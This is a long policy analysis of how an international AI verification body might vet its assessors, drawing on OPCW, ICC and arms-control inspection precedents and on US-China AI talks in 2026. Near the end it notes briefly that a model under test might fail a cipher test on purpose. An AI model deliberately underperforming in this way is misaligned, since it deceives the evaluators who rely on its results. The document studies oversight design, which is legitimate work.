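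The OPCW's description of Inspector A's role as "minor" deserves some caution, because the OPCW was judging people who had accused it of getting a major case wrong. The contents of the USB drive are firmer evidence, since they do not depend on anyone's opinion of his work. But the inquiry was about secrecy, so it could not show which side was right about the cylinders. An inspector who breaks the rules may still have a sound technical objection.

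A background investigation would probably not have predicted any of this. Inspector A first joined the OPCW in 1997 and Inspector B in 1998. Both rose to team leader, left, and returned at a lower grade, A in 2016 and B in 2015. The OPCW had therefore seen more than ten years of each man's work, which is better evidence than most clearances are based on. It does not allege in its report that either man acted for money or for a government. They disagreed with a conclusion long after they were hired.

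An AI assessor who believed that the body had wrongly declared a model safe could reach the same point. The transcripts would be the most convincing proof, but publishing them would also publish the attack. The OPCW responded to the Douma leaks with more training, annual written undertakings from staff and a review of its secrecy rules. An AI body would also need a way for dissenters to be heard without going outside the organisation. It could let them attach a sealed objection to the finding and require cleared specialists of other nationalities to answer it.

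The inquiry also showed that an organisation has limited power over people who have left. Both men refused to cooperate. The OPCW could offer to pay for their travel to The Hague, but it could not make them come or search their homes. It never established who had given the paper to the website. In April 2020 Syria, the country under investigation, sent the organisation a list of formal questions about the inquiry and asked it to publish them (OPCW, 2020).

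### Dependence on the host state

The Netherlands protected the Court from Cherkasov and has also tried to protect the OPCW. In 2018 the Dutch defence minister accused GRU officers of attempted cybercrimes against the OPCW, infonews.ca reported. In 2023 hackers broke into the Court's own systems, and the Court thought their purpose was probably espionage, according to *ICC says cyberattack was espionage attempt*. Vetting staff doesn't prevent such attacks, so an AI body could lose the transcripts to hackers even if it vetted every assessor perfectly.

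How the AIVD discovered Cherkasov is not public. CBS News noted that the American complaint does not say what tipped off the Dutch. It might have been a clue that the Court could have found with a better online search, or an intercepted message or foreign informant available only to an intelligence service. An intelligence source seems more likely, given how well he had passed everyone else's checks. The answer matters for judging how much an organisation could achieve by spending more on its own vetting.

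The Dutch had their own reasons to act. The AIVD described Cherkasov as a threat to the Netherlands and its allies as well as to the Court. The interests of the Netherlands and the Court might not have coincided if the intern had been working for the United States or Britain, which are Dutch allies in NATO. The AIVD might not have been looking for such a person, and if it had found one, it might have preferred to raise the matter privately with the allied government rather than warn the Court.

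A host can also turn away people who have done nothing wrong. The Netherlands refused Cherkasov entry on its own authority and informed the Court. If a host did the same to a genuine scientist on the basis of secret evidence, the organisation could not independently check whether the accusation was true. The AIVD published the document describing Cherkasov's cover story so that outsiders could judge some of the evidence, but intelligence services will not always be willing to do that.

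Governments also controlled Cherkasov's punishment, and the Court he tried to infiltrate has no say in whether he goes home. A Brazilian court convicted him of fraud in July 2022. The affidavit gives his sentence as 15 years, while Meduza gives it as five. Eckel reports in *Brazil Orders Russian Man Who Spent Years As 'Deep-Cover' Agent* that a Brazilian judge has since ordered his deportation. Meduza, citing Bloomberg, reported on 1 December 2026 that Russia was offering to exchange him for Letícia Villar, a Brazilian beach soccer player whom a Russian court had jailed over about six grams of hashish.

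The location of an AI body's headquarters would therefore partly determine who did its counterintelligence. If it were in San Francisco, the FBI would be well placed to notice a Chinese intelligence officer with a Brazilian passport, but Beijing would have little reason to believe the FBI's accusations. Washington would likewise have little reason to believe accusations from China's security service if the body were in Shanghai. Both governments could more easily accept a smaller host country that they trusted, but that country would probably learn of many spies only if a larger country's intelligence service told it.

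## Today's AI institutions and the published treaty proposals

Britain and the United States already have national institutes whose staff test unreleased AI models for dangerous abilities. An international AI body would probably recruit from these institutes or ask governments to lend it staff. The institutes' hiring rules would therefore partly determine which experts were available and what checks they had already passed.

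### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. According to its recruitment page, *Careers*, AISI has access to several of the most capable models before companies release them. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Its other jobs are open only to people who meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or a permanent right to live in Britain.

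Vetting depends on the job, and some jobs require only the usual checks on new staff. In *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, AISI asks for a criminal record check and the government's basic pre-employment check, and strongly prefers people who are eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check. In *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, it requires a Security Check and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting. Two researchers at the same institute can therefore have passed very different checks, and an AI body that borrowed one of them would need to ask which checks that person had passed.

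For the formal clearances, AISI stresses residence. A Counter Terrorist Check or Security Check usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting usually requires ten, probably because British investigators often cannot search foreign records. For the same reason, an international AI body could ask every country where an assessor had recently lived to run checks, as NATO's members do for one another. But if an assessor had only just left their home country, its government would still hold nearly all the records.

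The Alan Turing Institute, a research institute in London, is stricter about candidates' origins than some other British employers in the field. For a post involving Developed Vetting that it advertised in June 2026, it would not process an application unless the candidate gave their country, county and town of birth.

### The American centre

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), employs only US citizens, according to *Careers at CAISSI* by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026. President Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre also works with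 outside experts through guest researcher arrangements, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. These experts are not employees, so the citizenship rule may not apply to them.

For one post on the centre's cyber team, NIST would consider only people who already had a top secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence. The work included comparing models' abilities with the methods of real attackers. NIST recruited through a fast-track procedure meant for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, and the clearance requirement must have left even fewer. Most people who already hold such a clearance work for the armed forces, the intelligence agencies or their contractors, and China would probably object to assessors from any of them.

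The person appointed must also file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. An AI body could require the same without any police powers, although it would struggle to check the answers. NIST's trial period would be less suitable. The agency may put new employees on a one-year trial, after which they lose their jobs unless it certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". In deciding, it can consider its own needs and interests. If the United States lent such an employee to an AI body during the trial, they would know that they might lose their job at home because of an unwelcome finding.

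In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that evaluators can work with models whose safeguards the companies have reduced or removed, and can test them in classified settings. A model without safeguards may answer questions that the public version refuses, so an evaluator could produce hazardous AI evidence in a properly run test.

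NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists among the centre's duties representing American interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An evaluator on loan from the centre would bring rare skills to an international AI body, but would expect to return to an employer whose duties include resisting some of the restrictions that the body might support.

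Other governments have few ways to judge the centre's work. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials to ask about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The centre's website does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents about its voluntary testing system to a non-profit group that had sued for them, despite having reached an agreement with the group. American evaluators who joined an international AI body might not be free to explain how they had tested models at home.

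### Exchanges and scientific panels

American evaluators may soon find it easier to work at similar institutes in friendly countries. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a draft bill dated 22 June, would establish the American centre in law and let it exchange staff and information with its foreign counterparts. The exchanges would exclude institutes in "foreign adversaries", a legal category that covers China. The international network of national AI institutes does not include China either. American and British evaluators could therefore learn each other's methods years before either had worked with a Chinese colleague.

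The bill would also protect companies that cooperate. The centre could not publish information from a company without that company's consent, and no American government body could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. These terms give companies good reason to be more open. An international AI body could not offer the same protection, because its purpose would be to find out whether a company had crossed a limit.

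The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so its officials and seconded experts go through the Commission's usual clearance procedure, in which their home state investigates them. The AI Act sets different conditions for members of the scientific panel that advises the office. They must be independent of AI companies, may not take instructions from anyone and must publish a declaration of interests. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, but these conditions concern their independence and are not a security clearance.

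The UN's scientific panel on AI has the easier task of assessing existing research, so the UN can choose its members from around the world without asking whether they can keep the details of an attack secret. The General Assembly decided in 2025 that the panel should have 40 members serving as individuals, with no more than two of the same nationality.

### Assessors who have worked for the companies

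Anyone who understands the most advanced models has probably worked for one of the companies that build them, or may want to. This has already caused trouble at the American centre. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as its director. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to change direction. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Fall resigned within three months of his predecessor.

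If the Post was right, better vetting would not have helped, because Burns's former employers were no secret. The government apparently had no settled rule on which past jobs disqualified a candidate. A former employer can count against a candidate either because the candidate might favour the company or because the government might be in dispute with it. An AI body would need to publish its rule before it considered any candidates, so that a member state could not use a conflict of interest as a pretext for excluding someone it disliked.

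The IAEA inspects so many sites that it can keep inspectors away from their former workplaces more easily than an AI body could, since the AI body would spend most of its time on a handful of companies. It could assign former OpenAI staff to judge Anthropic's models instead of OpenAI's, but any OpenAI shares they still held might rise in value if Anthropic had to delay a release. Assessors would therefore have to sell their shares in all the companies under assessment and observe a waiting period before taking a job at any of them.

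Many candidates also have ties to more than one country. Just Security cites an estimate that, in July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. It also cites a count that 72 percent of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. The American centre can hire such people only if they have become citizens.

These careers weaken the case for home-state vetting. Suppose the Chinese cryptographer had moved to California at 22 and worked there for 15 years. Beijing would have their school records and perhaps a file on their parents, but their bank accounts, tax returns and former colleagues would be in the United States. A Chinese investigation would therefore reveal little about debts or unexplained wealth. An American investigation would reveal more, but Beijing might doubt the independence of anyone who had passed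 one. If the cryptographer had two nationalities and only one state investigated, as is the EU's practice, the investigation could miss most of their adult life.

### Few experts, high pay and short deadlines

The pool of possible assessors is small. In an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The group critical to building the most capable models probably numbers in the hundreds. They reached the rough figure of 5,000 by adding up the 2,708 people credited on six companies' models, then allowing for companies that do not publish such lists. It includes many people who can build a model but could not judge whether it had found a new attack on a cipher.

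Government pay makes it hard to recruit even a few of them. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a February job notice, offered $121,785 to $197,200 a year. That is more than most nuclear and chemical inspectors earn, but far less than AI companies pay senior engineers. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, puts the top of the federal pay scale at around $250,000 and calls this a fraction of what a median AI specialist can earn in industry. The House bill would let the American centre pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns. AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to its researchers' basic salaries.

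An AI body with ordinary international salaries could still attract people who were committed to the work, had already made their money or were early in their careers. But low pay could give governments and companies more influence. A government could offer to top up the salary of an expert it had lent, as West Germany and Japan once did at the UN. A company could let an assessor know that a much better job would be waiting. Higher pay would reduce both temptations. Paying 100 assessors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about an eighth of the IAEA's regular budget in 2022 but a small sum for the governments and companies concerned.

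An AI body would also have less time than the older inspectorates, because an AI company may replace its best model within months. Findings can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Scher and colleagues point out that a new way of prompting an old model could make it perform much better on an important test. The body might then have to re-examine a model it had declared safe, and the second group of assessors would need access to the first group's transcripts.

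The deadlines in the draft treaty are too short for vetting to begin after a concern is raised. A state would have five days to answer another state's concern about a possible violation. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because they thought the ten days allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention were too long for AI. If the treaty's governing council called for an inspection of a suspected site, the state would have to grant access within 24 hours. No government could complete a background investigation in that time, so assessors would need to pass all their checks before anyone knew which model or site they would examine.

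### What the draft treaty provides

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI until it is safe. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern a technical body that did much of the work.

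The draft assigns inspection and testing to several groups of people, with different rules for each.

| Task | Who would do it | Who could reject them | Main secrecy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving training runs | Inspectors representing the United States and China, at the training site | Not specified | They may not take away data or storage devices |
| Auditing high-risk organisations | Auditors provided by the United States and China | Not specified | Reports to the council must protect secrets as far as possible |
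| Inspecting a suspected site | A team drawn from lists of approved inspectors | The inspected state and the state that requested the inspection | The team may tell the council only what is relevant to the treaty |
| Testing finished models | The technical body's own officials | Not specified | States may receive a summary, but not access to other states' models |

The articles on these tasks do not mention background investigations or clearances. Scher and colleagues present the draft as an illustration and leave many details to annexes, so they have not necessarily rejected vetting. But they oppose giving the technical body its own intelligence service, arguing that this would be unprecedented and that states already have strong reasons to watch one another. Without such a service, the technical body would be limited to checks like those the International Criminal Court's vetting office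 carries out, or would have to ask governments to investigate.

For training runs, the draft allows home-state direction. The American and Chinese inspectors would openly represent their governments, and either could withhold approval or demand changes. Because both would have to agree, a false assurance from one side would not be enough to approve a run. But either government could still use its inspector to delay the other's permitted work by refusing approval without justification.

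The arrangement does much less to prevent leaks. Inspectors would see how a company trained its model, because they would have to check that the training code used only approved methods. The ban on removing storage devices would stop them from copying the code, but a good engineer could remember a useful idea. The draft lets the technical body give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks there. That would protect military secrets without anyone deciding which inspectors were trustworthy.

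The number of inspectors could be large. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the 10²² limit in around a week. Many universities and small companies could afford that, and each run above the limit would need written approval from two on-site inspectors. The technical body could create a presumption of approval for some kinds of work, such as medical technology. Without one, the two governments might have to clear hundreds of people, leaving little time to examine each one thoroughly.

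For inspections of suspected sites, the draft gives both the accused state and its accuser a say in who takes part. This goes further than the IAEA's system, in which only the inspected state can object. It would stop the accused state from filling the team with sympathisers and the accuser from filling it with its own intelligence officers. Preparing the lists in advance would also help to meet the 24-hour deadline. But the article has no remedy if a state approves too few people or only weak ones. Requiring a minimum number of approved specialists in each subject would make that harder.

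### The technical body's own officials

The officials who tested finished models would have the job most like that of the Chinese cryptographer. They would work at the technical body's facilities or at monitored data centres, and could examine a model for dangerous abilities. The members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would pay for the organisation. The articles that create the technical body and its tests do not specify how it would choose these officials or what nationalities they could have. They also contain no equivalent of Article 100 of the UN Charter, so nothing in them forbids the officials from taking instructions from a government.

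The secrecy rules also seem to conflict. States may receive only a summary of test results, but the technical body must give separate American and Chinese verification efforts everything relevant to compliance, unfiltered. The draft is unclear about which rule would apply to a transcript that contained an attack. If the technical body had to hand over the transcript, vetting its officials strictly would achieve little, because both governments would receive the attack anyway.

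The draft treaty gives dissenters more protection than the OPCW gave its inspectors in the Douma case. It covers people who in good faith report violations, or other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent such reports, and states would offer asylum to the people who made them. An assessor who thought the technical body had ignored a dangerous training run could lawfully object. But the assessor could report to any state in the treaty, including their own, so a government could encourage its nationals to bring it secret evidence and describe them as whistleblowers. Requiring them to go first to a panel of cleared specialists inside the organisation would reduce this risk, provided the panel had to reply quickly.

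### Screening by contacts and access

Just Security proposes a way for American AI companies to vet foreign employees without excluding whole nationalities. Checks would be stricter for people with more dangerous access. For most employees, a company would check only their immigration status and whether they appeared on government lists of restricted people. It would look more closely at the foreign contacts of employees who query unreleased models or test whether the models can help with weapons or cyberattacks. The few who could copy a model or disable its safeguards would face the strictest vetting, including a detailed questionnaire, continuous checks and questions about money and foreign influence.

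An AI body could quite easily adopt the idea of matching checks to access. It might check assessors lightly if they read only a summary, and much more thoroughly if they read the full attack. This would save time and leave fewer people with secrets to leak. Just Security also recommends that companies record what employees ask a model and what it answers, because a model can produce secret information that nobody has stored in a file. An AI body could keep such records without police powers, and if an attack leaked, they would show which assessors had seen it.

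The check on contacts would exclude most Chinese assessors, so the body could instead check whether candidates had declared their ties honestly. A cryptographer with a brother at a military laboratory could still work on most cases after disclosing the tie, but would lose the job for concealing it. But Sergey Cherkasov passed the International Criminal Court's checks with a false life story, which suggests that an organisation without intelligence files might miss a lot.

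Just Security's proposal relies on governments for some of that intelligence. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told American security agencies to partner with AI companies and listed staff vetting as one way to help them. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive information to itself and give companies only a recommendation. For an AI body, this would work like the EU's system, except that a different government would give the verdict. The body would learn that the US government distrusted an assessor, but not whether the reason was a secret payment or Chinese citizenship.

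The body's own checks would be better suited to finding assessors' ties to companies. It could ask every assessor, whatever their nationality, about shares, research grants, job offers and close relatives in the industry. It could confirm some answers in public records and others with former colleagues. These checks would not reveal a government's instructions, but they would address conflicts of interest that an American or Chinese security clearance might not cover.

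American export law could still restrict the work of an assessor who passed every check. The law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A company may need a separate licence for each foreign employee, and must keep the employee away from the controlled work while the application is pending. There are exceptions for nationals of some partner countries but not for Chinese nationals, and the policy is to refuse licences that would give Chinese nationals access to military technology. Just Security concludes that companies may have to keep some employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model.

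An AI body would most need its assessors to run or review those tests. The United States would therefore have to create an exemption for the body's staff before a Chinese assessor could take part. It has already made a narrower exemption for IAEA inspectors at American nuclear companies.

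## What the United States and China could each accept

An exemption from export law would make it legal for a Chinese assessor to read American evidence, but Washington would still need a reason to allow it. Beijing would also need a reason to let Americans judge Chinese models. When rival states have opened weapons sites to each other, they have usually sent their own people as inspectors.

### Whose inspectors rivals have used

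In April 2026 Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held an online research event on what arms control could teach AI governance. Participants used a database of 99 verification mechanisms from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, sorted the mechanisms by who carried them out. In agreements between two states, the parties checked each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements among several states, the parties did the checking in only 53 percent of cases, a body created by the treaty in 26 percent, and an existing outside body in 21 percent.

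Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the same data, think the choice between national and international inspectors depends mainly on how many states take part. Two states can manage inspections of each other, but many states would struggle to coordinate them. Governments also find it harder to dismiss a neutral organisation's findings as political. Precedent therefore suggests that the United States and China would use their own inspectors for a two-country AI agreement, but would be more likely to accept an international staff if they wanted most other countries to join.

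Institutions ran only 21 percent of all the mechanisms, but they carried out nine of the 13 "challenge" verifications, in which one state asks for a check because it suspects another. States may prefer a neutral inspector when the result could be embarrassing, but 13 cases are too few to be sure.

The data have other limits. They count a treaty with five mechanisms five times and leave out negotiations that collapsed over the choice of inspectors. The categories show who inspected, but not who had checked the inspectors' backgrounds or how well they did the job. Many of the bilateral mechanisms come from treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had similar weapons and knew roughly what they would find, whereas an American company and a Chinese one may not have similar models.

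### The inspector lists in the INF and New START treaties

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

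Under the inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them rather than neutral outsiders. Within a day of the treaty taking effect, each side gave the other separate lists of aircrew, inspectors for short visits and monitors who would live beside the factories, with up to 200 names each. The other side had 20 days to respond.

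Either side could strike a resident monitor from the list by calling that person unacceptable. Each side was also to confirm its agreement to short-visit inspectors, but the protocol did not include the same open-ended ground for refusing them. Once inspections had begun, the host could have any inspector removed if it determined that the person had broken the inspection rules, had ever committed a crime on its territory or had ever been expelled from it. The START treaty of 1991 sharpened the distinction by limiting objections to short-visit inspectors to cases of indictment, conviction or expulsion. A state could still refuse a resident monitor as unacceptable.

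The likely reason is that a monitor who spends years in one town has far more chance to recruit an informant than a visitor who leaves after a day. An AI assessor who worked inside a company for months would be more like the monitor, so both governments would probably want full discretion to refuse that person.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, has a similar rule for inspectors whom the host has already accepted. Under the text reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the host can have the other side promptly recall inspectors who are under indictment, have been convicted or expelled, or have broken the inspection rules. A host could not cite an inspector's expertise or a quarrel with another government, as Iran in effect did with the IAEA. But every government controls its own border and has some influence over its prosecutors, so a determined one could create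 the grounds it needed, though it would still have to accuse a particular person of something.

Neither side expected INF inspectors to be independent. They needed permission from the government that had sent them to disclose what they had learned, whereas OPCW inspectors may not tell their own governments what they learn. Because the INF system allowed governments to direct their own inspectors, each side's vetting had only to ensure that its people did not defect or talk to outsiders.

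Both sides could tolerate this because the inspectors saw so little. They could view and measure the outside of a banned missile but not examine its interior. Escorts accompanied them and, on short visits, took instant photographs at their request, because the inspectors could not take their own. Each side kept a print. Reading the transcripts of a model's work reveals more than these inspections did, and is closer to examining the missile's interior.

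Lists agreed in advance made inspections fast. Once a visiting team named the site it wanted to see, the host had nine hours to get it there. Two other measures would make it harder for one government's people to act alone. Teams could include inspectors from other countries, as *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992) allows in a British law on arms inspections. Storerooms could open only when both sides are present, as the INF protocol required for those holding inspection equipment.

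### Separate American and Chinese verification

The MIRI draft treaty follows the INF example in part. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding AI chips, so the United States and China would each verify compliance with their own satellites and intelligence services. Each could also veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body, and the two would have to agree on who leads it. Scher and colleagues argue that this would give both governments the assurance they need while limiting their autonomy as little as possible.

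The two governments would find it easier to accept each using staff it had vetted itself than sharing a staff, because neither would have to trust anyone the other had chosen. There are precedents in bilateral treaties that protect each side's own monitoring equipment. In the Uppsala data, all ten clauses that forbid a state to interfere with another's satellites and similar equipment come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven that forbid concealing things from that equipment.

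Satellites can find a data centre and estimate its power use, but they can't show whether a model or its expert users worked out how to break a cipher. China could learn that about an American model only if Washington let someone from China see the evidence or Beijing stole it. The veto also moves the problem of governments directing their own nationals from the staff to the council above them. For example, an American assessor could honestly report that an American model had crossed a threshold, and the US government could then block the technical body's decision to act on the report.

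### What the two governments said in 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI became a regular subject. After the September meeting in Washington, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the next round was due in November.

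Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Nothing announced so far requires either government to let foreign assessors read transcripts.

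At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. Trump said the same day that he would not allow strong regulations meant to control or suppress the technology.

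Bessent later described a more specific agreement, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI only in general terms. A promise about military decisions is also easier to make than one about inspections, because it requires neither government to show the other anything.

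Neither government appears to have said who should vet the staff of an international AI body, so their likely positions can only be inferred from their other actions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States is therefore unlikely to want a Chinese engineer reading how an American company trained its best model. It might be more willing to share evidence of a danger that threatened both countries if the company's methods could be removed from that evidence.

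China has a different reason for caution. An assessor who examined a Chinese company's training records would learn which chips the company had used and how well it had managed without better chips. Washington could use that information to tighten its export controls. Beijing might therefore prefer to let American assessors test finished Chinese models but keep them out of the data centres. However, a treaty that limited training would require assessors to go there.

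Personal contacts have also become more politically dangerous. In the autumn, reports appeared of spying allegations involving the head of the American chip company Nvidia and a Chinese national. China's foreign ministry called them groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised secrets. Whether or not the allegations are true, an American official who approved a Chinese assessor amid such suspicion would be risking their career.

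The two countries' laws add to the mistrust. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. It also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights, and it does not prove that any particular scientist has received an order. But a Chinese assessor who wanted to refuse such an order would have little legal protection at home. American law places no such general duty on citizens, although a special court can order phone companies, landlords and other named people to help with foreign intelligence surveillance.

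The legal difference matters less than American officials may suggest, because a government can pressure people without a law, for example by withdrawing a clearance they need for their next job. An AI treaty could require both countries to exempt the body's staff from any duty to help intelligence services. The exemption would give an honest assessor grounds to refuse, but neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping its promise.

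### Four ways to choose the assessors

The United States and China could accept each other's clearances, leave vetting to an international AI body, combine the two, or have no shared staff. The table compares these arrangements for work that involves reading an attack.

| Arrangement | Freelance leaks | Home-state direction | Political vetoes | Expertise | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each accepts the other's clearances | Good checks, if the home state also wants to prevent the leak | Almost no protection | Each state can keep its own nationals out | Governments can send their best people, but may not | Fast if the lists already exist |
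| The body vets alone | Weak checks without police or bank records | May find hidden ties, but not instructions | Fewest formal vetoes | Widest choice, including people who have emigrated | Slow to set up, then fast |
| National clearance, the body's own checks and authorisation, and a limited right of objection | Best checks | A little better than clearances alone | Home state and inspected state can both exclude people | Smallest pool | Slowest to set up, then fast |
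| No shared staff | No foreign assessor can leak | Both sides assume it | Each state can withhold its evidence | Each side has only its own specialists | Fast at home, slow or impossible abroad |

Beijing wants to choose its own representatives, and it could if the two countries accepted each other's clearances. No foreign investigator would question Chinese scientists about their families and debts, and the Chinese government could send the cryptographer it trusted most. Washington would object to that cryptographer because Beijing trusted them, and Beijing would object for the same reason to an American evaluator with a top secret clearance and ten years at the National Security Agency.

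The arrangement could still work for an attack that both countries' models could carry out, since both governments would want to keep it from everyone else. But someone would first have to establish that Chinese models could carry it out, and the Chinese government might not want to say whether they could.

If the international body alone vetted its staff, governments would find it hardest to fill the staff with loyal officials. The body could also hire Chinese-born researchers in California without asking Beijing. Beijing might then complain that these "Chinese" assessors were effectively Americans, while some officials in Washington might still regard them as Chinese. An assessor's citizenship would not satisfy either government if each wanted representatives loyal to it.

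The United States would probably treat a working attack on widely used encryption like a weapons design, which it does not show to uncleared IAEA inspectors. It would also worry that the international body's investigators could miss a professional spy, as the International Criminal Court did with Cherkasov. China would want to know who the investigators were. If most came from American or allied security services, few Chinese scientists would hand over their bank statements.

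Vetting by both the home state and the international body would offer more assurance than vetting by either alone. The home state would search its records and vouch for the person. The body would interview them, check their publications and ties to companies, employ them on a contract that forbade outside instructions, and decide which pages they could read. The inspected state could object, within limits. Governments could give the body intelligence without receiving any in return, as they did with UNMOVIC, so that assessors had no official reason to pass information back to them.

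The drawback is that an assessor would have to satisfy three parties. Beijing could refuse to clear an independent-minded scientist, and Washington could object to one loyal to Beijing, leaving only people whom both governments found harmless. Requiring a minimum number of cleared specialists and setting deadlines for answers would reduce this risk. Objections could be limited to the grounds used in New START, with a few unexplained refusals allowed each year when the evidence against a person came from a secret source.

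Washington would probably demand the right to refuse more than a few of the people who would read the most dangerous material. Beijing would suspect that the United States meant to reject everyone who had worked at a Chinese state laboratory, including many of the best candidates. One option, based on the INF compromise, is to give both governments an unlimited right to refuse people who would work inside a company for months, and a narrow right to refuse those who would come for a day to read a selected passage in a guarded room. The rule would be the same for both countries, but it would be harder on the one with fewer specialists.

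Having no shared staff comes closest to what the two governments are doing now. American evaluators would test American models, Chinese evaluators would test Chinese ones, and officials would exchange warnings and summaries. Decrypting a test message could prove that a model had broken a cipher, but failing to decrypt one would not prove that it couldn't, because the model might fail on purpose or its owners might want it to fail. This is a serious weakness because a government would more often want to deny that a threshold had been crossed than to prove it.

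Either country's experts could run their own tests on the other's model through a restricted connection. But if the model could break a cipher, the testers might learn the method. They would then hold hazardous AI evidence without an international body having vetted them. An arrangement with no shared staff therefore protects secrets only as long as neither country insists on testing the other's claims properly.

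For the next few years, both governments would probably accept no shared staff. They might accept teams of openly national inspectors for tasks such as counting chips. The combined arrangement is the most plausible way to let foreigners read a full attack, but nothing either government said in 2026 suggests it is ready for that.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows why better clearances might do little to reassure a rival. Suppose the body has 20 assessors. Each has a chance *a* of leaking for their own reasons and a chance *b* of acting on instructions from their government. The chance that one assessor does neither is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so the chance that at least one of the 20 is compromised is:

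1 − [(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]^20

Suppose also that a national clearance cuts each person's chance of leaking on their own initiative from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The results depend heavily on the other risk.

| | No home-state direction (*b* = 0) | 10 percent chance of direction (*b* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without clearances (*a* = 2%) | 33% | 92% |
| With clearances (*a* = 0.5%) | 10% | 89% |

Clearances remove more than two thirds of the danger if governments never direct their nationals, but they barely change the total danger if each assessor has a 10 percent chance of receiving and following instructions. Two officials who agree about how well clearances work could therefore disagree about whether they are worth having, because they differ on how likely such instructions are.

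All these inputs are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them. A clearance could also raise *b*, because the home state learns from the investigation how to put pressure on the person. If there were otherwise no risk of the state directing that person, an increase of about 1.5 percentage points would cancel the whole benefit.

The formula also treats the assessors as independent, which is unrealistic because Beijing would not make a separate random decision about each Chinese assessor. Suppose instead that ten assessors are American and ten are Chinese, and that each government has a 10 percent chance of directing all ten of its nationals and otherwise directs none. The chance of at least one compromised assessor is then 46 percent without clearances and 27 percent with them. Clearances look useful again, but a government that directs its nationals would compromise half the staff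 at once, and colleagues of the same nationality would be no check on one another.

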